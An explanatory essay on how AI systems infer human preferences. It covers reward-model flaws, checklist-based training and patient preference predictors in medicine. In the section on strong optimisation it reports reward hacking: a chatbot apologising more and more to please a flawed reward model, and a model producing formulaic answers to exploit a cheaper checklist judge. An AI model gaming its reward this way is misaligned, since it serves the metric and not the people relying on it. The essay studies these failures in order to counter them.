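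Correctness and format always go together in the mathematics questions of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The correct solution puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading, so a reward model could get every question right by looking for the box. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats and found that accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. That is still far above chance, so the model was still responding partly to correctness, but format clearly had a large effect.

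They also tried paraphrases, typos and other changes that should leave the better answer better. The ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, in some cases doing worse than chance. A reward model they trained themselves fell from 94% to 78% on ordinary chat and from 87% to 66% on reasoning. Training it to give paraphrases similar scores reduced the fall by half on chat and by about a quarter on reasoning, but lowered accuracy on the original questions by 2 or 3 points. The training also helped with kinds of changes not in the training data, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than recognising paraphrases.

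A reward model should also change how it ranks answers when the request changes. One person may want a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another needs an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that each called for one of four answers in different styles. The best model chose correctly between two answers 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and among all four 49% of the time, compared with 25%. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, and people checked only a fifth of the data, so some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. Even so, these reward models seem to rely heavily on a general standard for good answers, which is a poor guide to what a particular person would want in an unusual situation.

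In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on human preferences, had it label more examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. This resembles learning considered judgments from ones that are easier to collect but less reliable. The larger model often did better than the small one on new examples from the same data set, but not reliably on other data sets, even ones about the same broad quality. A method that keeps the larger model's internal representations close to their state before this training was best or equal best in 41 of 60 comparisons. But one larger model trained this way on a data set of helpfulness judgments scored 0.3 points higher than the small model on that data set and 2.6 points lower on another.

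### What strong optimisation adds

Training a chatbot against a reward model makes these errors more serious, because it moves the chatbot towards whatever the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The chatbot apologized more and more until its training collapsed. A test on ordinary answers might well have missed the flaw, because few such answers contain many apologies.

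Average scores can hide such flaws even after training. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots trained against a visual reward model that separated success from failure well overall, and found that training could increase both successes and wrong-object failures. Suppose a robot fetching medicine at first picks up the right one in 40 of 100 attempts, the wrong one in 10 and nothing in 50. If training changes these figures to 70, 25 and 5, the success rate rises, but a person who would rather get nothing than the wrong medicine may be worse off.

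Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked this process in language models trained with checklists of what a good answer should contain. A cheap model, GPT-4o mini, scored answers during training. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to unfamiliar questions. On medical questions, scores from Claude peaked at 31% after about 240 steps and then fell to around 28%, while scores from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, scores from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

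The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant bias could not make its score fall while the other score rose. Its errors might have changed as the answers did, though Yang and colleagues also found that later answers were more uniform and formulaic, which fits the view that the model was exploiting the checklist. To counter this, they ignored a random 30–50% of the checklist at each step, so that no single trick earned points every time. This slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On science questions, the final score was near 53%, still well below its peak.

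#### How much optimisation the data can support

The damage should depend on how many judgments the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true reward anyone can gain. Leaving out a factor for how many of the compared answers suit a given prompt, it is roughly

$$\text{gain} \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log M\}}.$$

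Here $\sigma$ is how much the true reward varies between answers, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $K$ measures how far optimisation has moved the chatbot from its starting point. Once $K$ is larger than $\log M$, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may lower the true reward. If the chatbot writes $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, $K$ is about $\log N - 1$ for large $N$. With 600 comparisons, $\log M$ is 6.4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,600 answers.

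Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern by using a large reward model in place of people and training smaller models on its choices. Over that range of data, the square root of $\log M$ fitted the best achievable gains very closely, far better than a straight line.

The theory assumes that the rewards of different answers are unrelated, so rating one gives no information about another and features don't help at all. The experiments followed the same pattern even though the reward models had to generalise to new prompts. But the formula is a rough guide, especially since no people took part. If the comparisons record hasty judgments, a million of them may support a lot of optimisation towards people's hasty preferences.

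A developer can also collect new ratings of the optimised chatbot's answers. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, this slows the divergence between predicted and true reward, but each new round of ratings helps less than the last.

### Reading a stated reward in context

Some methods handle situations nobody has judged by changing how a system interprets what people have told it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and she tests it on maps of dirt and grass but forgets about lava. If the robot meets lava and follows her reward literally, it may drive straight through, because nothing she wrote penalises it.

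Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as evidence about what she wants only in the situations she wrote it for. It assumes that she tends to write rewards that work well there:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big).$$

The true weights are $w^*$ and the stated ones $\tilde w$. $\tilde\phi$ gives the average features of the robot's behaviour on the training maps $\tilde M$ when it follows the stated weights, and $\beta$ is how good the engineer is at writing rewards. The training maps have no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her leaving it out. It can then score each route by the lowest value that any still-plausible reward gives it, and choose the route with the highest score.

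The same reasoning applies to the company's chatbot. Suppose an engineer has seen only long accurate answers and short inaccurate ones, and writes a reward of 2 for length and nothing for accuracy. A chatbot that takes this reward literally will write long answers whether or not they are accurate. Inverse reward design treats every pair of weights that adds up to 2 as equally well supported, including $a = 3$ for accuracy and $b = -1$ for length, which would mean customers dislike length. If the candidate weights range from this pair to the engineer's own, the worst case is 2 for a long accurate answer, 0 for a short accurate one and −1 for a long inaccurate one. A cautious chatbot chooses the answer with the best worst case, so it writes long, accurate answers.

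But if $a$ really is 3 and $b$ is −1, customers would have preferred a short accurate answer, which the chatbot never tries. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. They expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential.

Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, an option given a value of zero under every candidate reward. If the reference point is "don't share the customer's records", the system will share them only if sharing scores better under every candidate. If the reference point is sharing, the system will share them unless sharing scores worse under every candidate. The stated reward doesn't determine which option should be the reference point, so choosing one can decide the outcome, much as ticking the box did.

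In their simulations, robots using the method largely avoided lava when the reward depended directly on what the sensors recorded. They did worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for a target. The method also assumes that the engineer's mistakes are fairly random and that the true reward, or something close to it, is among the candidates.

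### Asking about cases that separate the features

If the system can ask questions, it can look for cases that the plausible rewards score differently. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) treats each reward the designer writes as reliable only in the current environment, and proposes new environments where the reward she writes would reveal the most about what she wants. For example, a robot could show the engineer a map with lava before encountering any.

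*CRED* (Tung, Kumar et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to comparisons. Its program tracks which weights are still plausible for features such as a route's length and how much of it crosses grass. It picks several very different sets of weights and works out the best route under each. Then it shows the user the two routes whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. If the existing map offers no revealing choice, the program alters the map, for instance by replacing grass with gravel. For the chatbot, this would mean asking customers to compare a short accurate answer with a long inaccurate one, because the candidates $a=2, b=0$ and $a=0, b=2$ predict opposite choices.

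In three simulated tasks, the inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at between 0.91 and nearly 1. A method that used only one environment and planned with its current best guess stopped improving at about 0.6. The researchers also had 25 people answer six questions for each of two tasks. For moving a robot arm over a table, the median correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.75 for the next best method, though this difference was not statistically significant. For choosing delivery routes, it was 0.78, compared with 0.57.

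The researchers had told participants what to prefer, for example that the arm should stay away from electronics. The results therefore show that people can teach a preference efficiently when they already know what it is. Someone who has never thought about the question may give an arbitrary answer to a strange comparison, even if the program rates that comparison as highly informative.

The method also needs a complete list of features. If a user mainly cares about not waking a baby, and noise is not on the list, the program won't design a comparison to test for it. And features of text are harder to vary separately than the surface of a road. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest generating two answers that differ in only one feature, but note that complete answers are rarely short. Shortening an answer while keeping it complete may also change its tone or clarity, and customers could be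 responding to those changes.

### Inferring new values from known ones

de Font-Reaulx takes a different approach to cases without precedents, based on the reasons people have for wanting things. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. A program that learns only from her choice may conclude that she likes being vaccinated. It would be more useful to infer that she wants to avoid flu and thinks the vaccine will help, because this also predicts what she would think of treatments she has never seen.

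He writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is what the outcome is worth to her in itself. Each impact is the difference the outcome makes, by her own estimate, to the expected value of some other outcome $x_i$. Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. If she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%, and she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, it is worth 12 to her. A new nasal spray that she expects to cut the risk to 5% is worth 15, so she would choose the spray.

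Separating her values from her beliefs also makes it possible to correct the beliefs. If the spray really cuts the risk only to 15%, it is worth 5, and an informed Miriam would choose the vaccine. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should act on such corrections, and gives the example of someone who smokes only because he believes it does little harm. If the chosen ideal conditions include accurate information about health, his idealised preference is not to smoke, but this does not settle whether anyone should stop him.

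The inference still requires knowing what Miriam believes, which can't be determined from her behaviour alone. It also can't supply $r(o)$ for something really new. Suppose an advertiser wants to build a talking copy of Miriam from her records. She would assign 15 to the convenience and −10 to the added risk of fraud, for a net value of 5. But if she would also find the copy disturbing in itself, and that outweighs the 5, she would prefer that it not be built. Her attitudes to fraud and convenience don't determine how disturbing she would find it.

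### When concepts come apart

In every choice the customer has made so far, keeping her records private has prevented strangers from learning about her and anyone from speaking as her. Her choices therefore can't show which of the two she cared about, just as the ratings couldn't separate accuracy from length. The difference matters for a talking copy built entirely from things she has already published, which would tell strangers nothing new but would speak as her. If she has never had a reason to distinguish the two, there may be no answer yet about which one matters to her.

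In situations far enough from her present life, she would also form new preferences. Suppose she is well off and says she would never sell her records, even if she were poor. She might well sell them if she became poor. Or suppose she says that if she were poor, she would have her lawyer negotiate a good price for them. We can set that answer aside because it assumes she could still afford a lawyer. Her refusal to sell is harder to dismiss. It may express a sincere present wish about how she should live, but acting on it could bind her to a wish she no longer has.

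Using the preference she would have when poor is not clearly better. She doesn't have that preference now and may never have it. It could also depend on how she became poor, because a long illness might change her differently from a failed business, so a prediction about what she would want "if she were poor" has to specify how it happened. An AI system that could influence what happened to her might steer her toward the preferences that were easiest to satisfy, and someone has to make sure it doesn't.

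When reasonable ways of extending a person's preferences to a new situation give different answers, it may be best to keep her out of that situation. A situation's being very different from the present is not in itself a reason to do so. A future with settlements on Mars and much faster trains might raise few new questions about what people value if their relationships and ideas of a good life stayed much the same, whereas a future full of imperfect copies of people would raise many. The drawback of avoiding unfamiliar situations is that some of them would turn out to be good.

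A system can follow this policy only if it can detect that her preferences are ambiguous. A reward model that gives each outcome a single score will also score the talking copy, and that score may look as certain as the one for an ordinary advert. The system would need to keep several interpretations of "privacy" that fit her past choices and check whether they imply different preferences about the copy.

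## Testing the inference and acting on what remains uncertain

A customer will never know everything relevant about the talking copy, so nobody can check what she would prefer if she did. But the company can test its method on easier versions of the question. It can have some customers spend a week considering the question, withhold their answers from the method, and see whether the method predicts those answers from what customers said after an hour.

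### Hiding the best conditions available

Suppose 20% of customers refuse to share their data after a minute's thought and 50% after an hour's. One method assumes that a week's thought will add another 30 percentage points, and predicts that 80% will refuse. Another assumes that each increase is a third of the one before, and predicts 60%. If 60% refuse in the hidden answers, the company can reject the first method. The second method implies that refusals would level off at 65% however long people went on thinking.

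The 65% is still an extrapolation. Another method might also predict 60% after a week but expect many people to change their minds back within a year, and answers collected after a week wouldn't show which method is right. A failed test is more informative than a successful one, because there is little reason to trust a method to extrapolate from a week to a lifetime if it can't extrapolate from a minute to an hour.

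The company should also compare the method with simple forecasts, such as "nobody will change her mind", which did better than all six models in the simulated reactor panels. The company should score predictions for individuals as well as averages, since a method can get the 60% right and still be wrong about who refuses.

### Comparing methods and changing the order

When the best conditions are still far from ideal, a company can compare methods that have different weaknesses, as Sturgis did with the regression and the deliberative poll. Suppose two methods each get yes-or-no questions right 70% of the time, and both give the answer yes when yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that yes is right is about 84%. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 70%. Disagreement shows that at least one method is wrong, but not which.

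Changing the order of the arguments tests whether the chosen conditions produce a single answer. In the earlier example, 70% or 40% of customers refused, depending on which case they read first. The company could give both groups another week and the same materials. If the figures then move to 58% and 55%, the order has mostly stopped affecting the answers. If they stay 30 points apart, a week's thought doesn't settle what many of these customers would prefer, and the company should report both figures.

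Agreement between the groups doesn't show that they are right, because both may have read the same false statistic. Simulated groups may also agree only because the model defaults to one answer, as apparently happened with the Korean groups.

### Asking people whether they agree

The company could also tell a customer, "We think you would refuse if you knew who buys your records", and ask whether that is right. If she understands the explanation and disagrees, the company has good reason to doubt its prediction.

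A customer's agreement with a prediction about her preferences is weaker evidence than her disagreement. She may agree to be polite, to end the conversation, or because a confident statement about her sounds plausible. A randomised comparison can measure part of this effect. The company shows half the customers the real prediction and the other half its opposite, with equally good reasons, and afterwards tells the second group the real prediction. If 80% accept the real prediction and 65% accept the opposite, most of the agreement has little to do with what the method found out about them.

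A "no" can also mislead if the prediction is about what someone would think under conditions further from her current ones. Someone who has never heard of data brokers may reject a conclusion that she would accept after a year of study. Her answer refutes the claim that she would readily agree, but it doesn't show what she would think after that year.

### Patients who can no longer speak

Doctors have to make such predictions when the person can't be asked. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

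The usual rule in many countries is substituted judgment, which requires whoever decides for S to make the choice she would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that this rule combines a counterfactual question with the ethical claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. Experiments can provide evidence on the question but not on the ethical claim.

To test how well relatives can infer a patient's wishes, researchers ask people who can still make their own decisions what they would want in hypothetical cases, and separately ask their relatives to guess the answers. In one case, someone is in a coma after a stroke, needs a breathing machine and is unlikely to wake, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such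 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patient and surrogate and 19,526 pairs of answers. The surrogates, mostly relatives, were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed her wishes with them.

Findings on the effect of discussion are mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 patient-surrogate pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences predicted them considerably more accurately.

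#### What 68% means

An accuracy figure means little unless we know how much patients agree with each other. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates predicted whether 200 patients would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, and 96% were right. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, and the surrogates identified only one of the five who would have refused it.

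*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz et al., 2007) compared surrogates with a crude rule that uses no information about the individual. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On the scenarios it covered, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than the others, which would explain why the surrogates did better than 68%.

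This result counts against the view that relatives should decide because they know the patient, but it doesn't make the rule a good guide to unusual patients. In one survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule would be wrong about anyone who would want to be kept alive in that state.

Relatives also tend to overestimate what they know. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over who lived with a partner or spouse. More than 80% felt that they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 81% depending on the question. Many errors were small. On average, people gave their partner's exact rating for only 5.1 of 11 matters, such as avoiding overtreatment, but for 8.6 they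 knew whether their partner considered the matter important. Still, those who felt they knew were more often right.

*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some surrogates' mistakes may come more from misjudging which risks the patient would accept than from not knowing the patient's values. A husband may know that his wife wants to live if she can recover, but misjudge how small a chance of recovery she would accept.

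### Computer predictions of patients' wishes

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey a large population about hypothetical treatments, then use traits such as age, sex and religion to predict what an incapacitated patient would choose. Earp and colleagues want to personalise this by training a language model further on the patient's emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires, with permission. Their version would also predict how the patient would want others to make the decision, and how sure the patient would be.

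Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built a preliminary version with data on 1,811 Swiss people. One model used only demographic traits, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted people's wishes about resuscitation better than their partners did, and the best model was right 70.6% of the time. In Meier and colleagues' study, which drew on the same Swiss survey, 63% of participants wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar in the larger sample, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time, so the best model improved on that by only 7 or 8 percentage points.

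Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, used the hidden-answer test on GPT-4. They created 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. GPT-4 saw 28 of each patient's choices between two treatments and predicted 20 others with about 70% accuracy. Its accuracy was 64% with ten examples and 53% with five, which is hardly better than guessing. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, they say it is still unclear whether language models can predict the choices of patients whose preferences differ from one another.

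Poor predictions may be due more to the method than to the data. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 of a person's moral choices as examples, but this hardly improved the models' predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices was right 82% of the time, so 20 choices can reveal a good deal about someone.

Average accuracy can also hide failures for particular groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often underdocument the preferences of marginalised patients. Suppose a predictor is correct for 75% of the patients in a group of 90 but only 45% of those in a group of 10, which is worse than a coin toss. Its overall accuracy is still 72%, which looks better than the 68% for relatives.

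#### Testing against real decisions

All these figures measure agreement with what people said about imagined illnesses. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accept that nobody can verify a prediction about an incapacitated patient beyond doubt. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she can't say whether they were right. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues suggest supplementing the hypothetical cases by studying patients close to losing capacity. Researchers would make predictions from earlier data, compare them with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity, and ask those who recover again.

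That would help to show how much the usual figures overstate accuracy. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Suppose a predictor matches 70% of the yes-or-no answers people gave while healthy, and a random 30% of people reverse their answers once they are ill. It then matches

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$$

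of their later wishes. A relative who knew exactly what the patient used to say would match only 70%.

### Whether accuracy is enough

Some critics think that relying on even an accurate predictor would fail to respect the patient. In their view, if doctors withhold a feeding tube from S because most women like her would refuse one, they ignore her own reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't require relatives to know a patient's reasons. If S had told her husband last month that she would refuse, few people would object to his reporting it without understanding why. This reply is fair when the evidence is her own statement, but it doesn't help much when the evidence is that she resembles other people.

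Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, turns this into a dilemma for the personalised predictor. If S's emails show what she would want, her family should read them, with their dates and context, because the family can't tell from a trained model's output whether she was joking. If the emails don't show this, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people's writing while still sounding like her. Marchegiani would instead have an AI system search her writing and quote the relevant passages, both for and against the treatment.

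I think the warning about sounding like her is right, but the dilemma leaves out evidence that is spread thinly.

 

Suppose S never mentioned feeding tubes, but hundreds of messages show how she felt about depending on others and how she coped with an earlier injury. No single passage settles the question, and a grieving family may find a long list of quotations hard to weigh. A predictor could help if tests showed it did better than both the crude rule and families who had read the passages. The search system needs testing too, because its choice of passages could sway the family.

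The accuracy a predictor needs also depends on its use. For a patient with no relatives, a predictor that is only as accurate as relatives usually are could be an improvement. Critics whom Earp and colleagues cite argue that a predictor should be demonstrably better than relatives if it is used to question their judgments or settle their disputes.

Patients and relatives may also disagree about who should decide. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of predictors, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 22% of patients still put family involvement first once they learned that relatives often don't know their preferences.

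Accuracy is also only one standard for reconstructing someone's wishes. In *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness*, Kok, van Erp and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies and found that some writers instead want a decision that fits the patient's life story or respects her ties to family and friends. These standards may matter most when S had never thought about the question and there is no earlier wish to match.

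### When nobody sees the rejected option

A researcher named Ahmad is preparing to test AI models on patient data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*, he can verify a model's choice only if the patient survives and later confirms it. If doctors follow a prediction that a patient would refuse treatment, and the patient dies, nobody learns what the patient would have said after being treated.

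*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a general version of this problem, in which an observer tries to work out whether a decision maker or an adviser is better informed. The decision maker repeatedly chooses between options, and the adviser recommends one each time. One of them knows everything the other knows and more. The observer sees the choices and recommendations, but only the results of the options that the decision maker picked.

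If the adviser and the decision maker each choose what they think best, the records may not show which of them is better informed. Suppose a safe option always pays 2 and a risky one pays either 1 or 3. In a third of cases, both pick the safe option. In another third, both pick the risky one, which pays 3 80% of the time. In the remaining third, the adviser recommends the risky option but the decision maker picks the safe one. In those cases, the risky option might have had an 80% chance of paying 3 (an average of 2.6) if the adviser is better informed, or a 40% chance (an average of 1.8) if the decision maker is. The records look the same either way because nobody sees what the risky option would have paid.

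The observer can succeed if the observer and the decision maker care only about winning the test and choose at the same time. With two options, the decision maker gains points equal to the payoff if their choices match and loses that many if they differ. She wins if her long-run average is at least zero.

Say that one option pays 3 and the other 1, and that only the adviser knows which is which. The decision maker can do no better than toss a coin. The adviser names the worse option, and her average score is

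$$\tfrac12(-3) + \tfrac12(1) = -1,$$

so the adviser wins. If she also knows the payoffs, she can pick the better option a quarter of the time. Her average is then zero whatever the adviser names, and she wins the tie.

But she now earns an average of 1.5 when she could have earned 3. Babichenko proves that tests that average a score over all rounds cannot avoid this loss. With two options, no such test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half of the achievable payoff, and choosing at random already guarantees half. If one party sees the other's choice first, no such test works in general, though one does when one option is safe and the adviser speaks first.

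This matters for hospitals because a relative who sees the computer's prediction before deciding is reacting to it. The hospital's problem is also harder than Babichenko's because his observer sees how good the chosen option was, while the hospital can't learn this from a patient who never recovers.

The paper suggests several fixes. The observer could run the test in a small and shrinking share of rounds and reward good results in the rest. The two parties could take turns deciding. Or they could both forecast the result of the chosen option, and the observer could compare their squared errors. Forecasting seems the most practical fix when inferring preferences. Before a recovering patient can speak, her relatives and the computer could each state the probability that she will approve of the treatment she received. Their scores would be evidence about patients who recover, though not directly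 about those who die.

### Choosing when only a range is known

Tests often leave a range of possible answers. The records from the two versions of the data page, for example, showed only that between 40% and 65% of customers prefer sharing. Suppose the company must apply one setting to everybody, and each customer who gets the wrong setting counts as a loss of 1. A setting's regret is its average loss per customer minus the average loss under the better of the two settings.

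| Setting for everyone | Loss if 40% prefer sharing | Loss if 65% prefer sharing | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share, errors cost the same | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Refuse, errors cost the same | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Share, wrongly sharing costs twice as much | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Refuse, wrongly sharing costs twice as much | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0 |

If wrongly sharing and wrongly refusing are equally bad, a company that wants to limit its maximum regret should share. If wrongly sharing is twice as bad, sharing is better only when more than two-thirds of customers want it. The whole range is below two-thirds, so refusing is better whatever the true figure is.

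The case for sharing is fragile. It fails once wrongly sharing is about 11% worse than wrongly refusing, and a leaked record may well be worse than a missed discount. It also fails if a false belief that affects choices on both pages lowers the true minimum of the range to 20%, because the maximum regret from sharing is then 0.60 and refusing is safer.

If customers can alter the setting, the 75% who choose consistently get what they chose under either default, so only the other quarter are at risk. A sharing default has a regret of 0.25 if none of that quarter want to share, and a refusing default has the same regret if all of them do. The two defaults therefore tie if wrongly sharing and wrongly refusing are equally harmful. If wrongly sharing is more harmful, the empty box is better.

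### Asking, waiting and keeping options open

The company can often avoid the choice by asking. Let $p$ be the probability that a customer prefers sharing, $c_r$ the cost of wrongly refusing, $c_s$ the cost of wrongly sharing and $k$ the cost of asking her. If her answer would be reliable, asking is worthwhile when

$$\min\{p\,c_r,\ (1-p)\,c_s\} > k.$$

Suppose either mistake costs her \$10 and answering costs her \$2 in time and annoyance. If the company is 60% sure that she wants to share, acting on its guess has an expected cost of \$4, so it should ask. The expected cost falls to \$1 if the company is 90% sure, and it should then act on its guess without asking. Asking is worth less when her answer would depend on the wording, and the company might do better to improve the explanation first.

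Waiting makes sense when more information is coming and one of the options can't be undone. Suppose selling a customer's records is worth \$5 to her if she would approve and costs her \$20 if she wouldn't, and there is an 85% chance she would. Selling now is worth \$1.25 on average. If a month's delay costs \$1 and she will have made up her mind by then, waiting is worth \$3.25 on average, because the company would sell only if she approved. The company should wait, even though selling now looks better than never selling.

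In medicine, waiting usually means continuing treatment, since death is irreversible. But this works against a patient who would have hated being kept alive, and her condition may change in ways that complicate the evidence of what she would want. Kok and colleagues describe patients who regain some awareness and whose behaviour then seems to conflict with what they once said. Doctors who wait should therefore set out in advance what they expect to learn and when they will review the decision.

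If the people deciding for a patient can't learn more, how sure they need to be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly stopping treatment is three times as bad as wrongly continuing it, they should stop only if they are more than 75% sure that she would want them to. A predictor's estimate of 70% is too low. But the ratio is itself a judgment about her values, and some people fear a long life without awareness more than an early death.

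It would be much better to ask her while she can still answer. Earp and colleagues discuss a proposal for the predictor to draft her advance directive, the document that records her wishes, so that she can correct and approve it. This could help the many people who never complete one. But she might leave a wrong answer in place for the same reasons customers leave a pre-ticked box alone, so she should answer the most important questions on a blank form before she sees the predictions.
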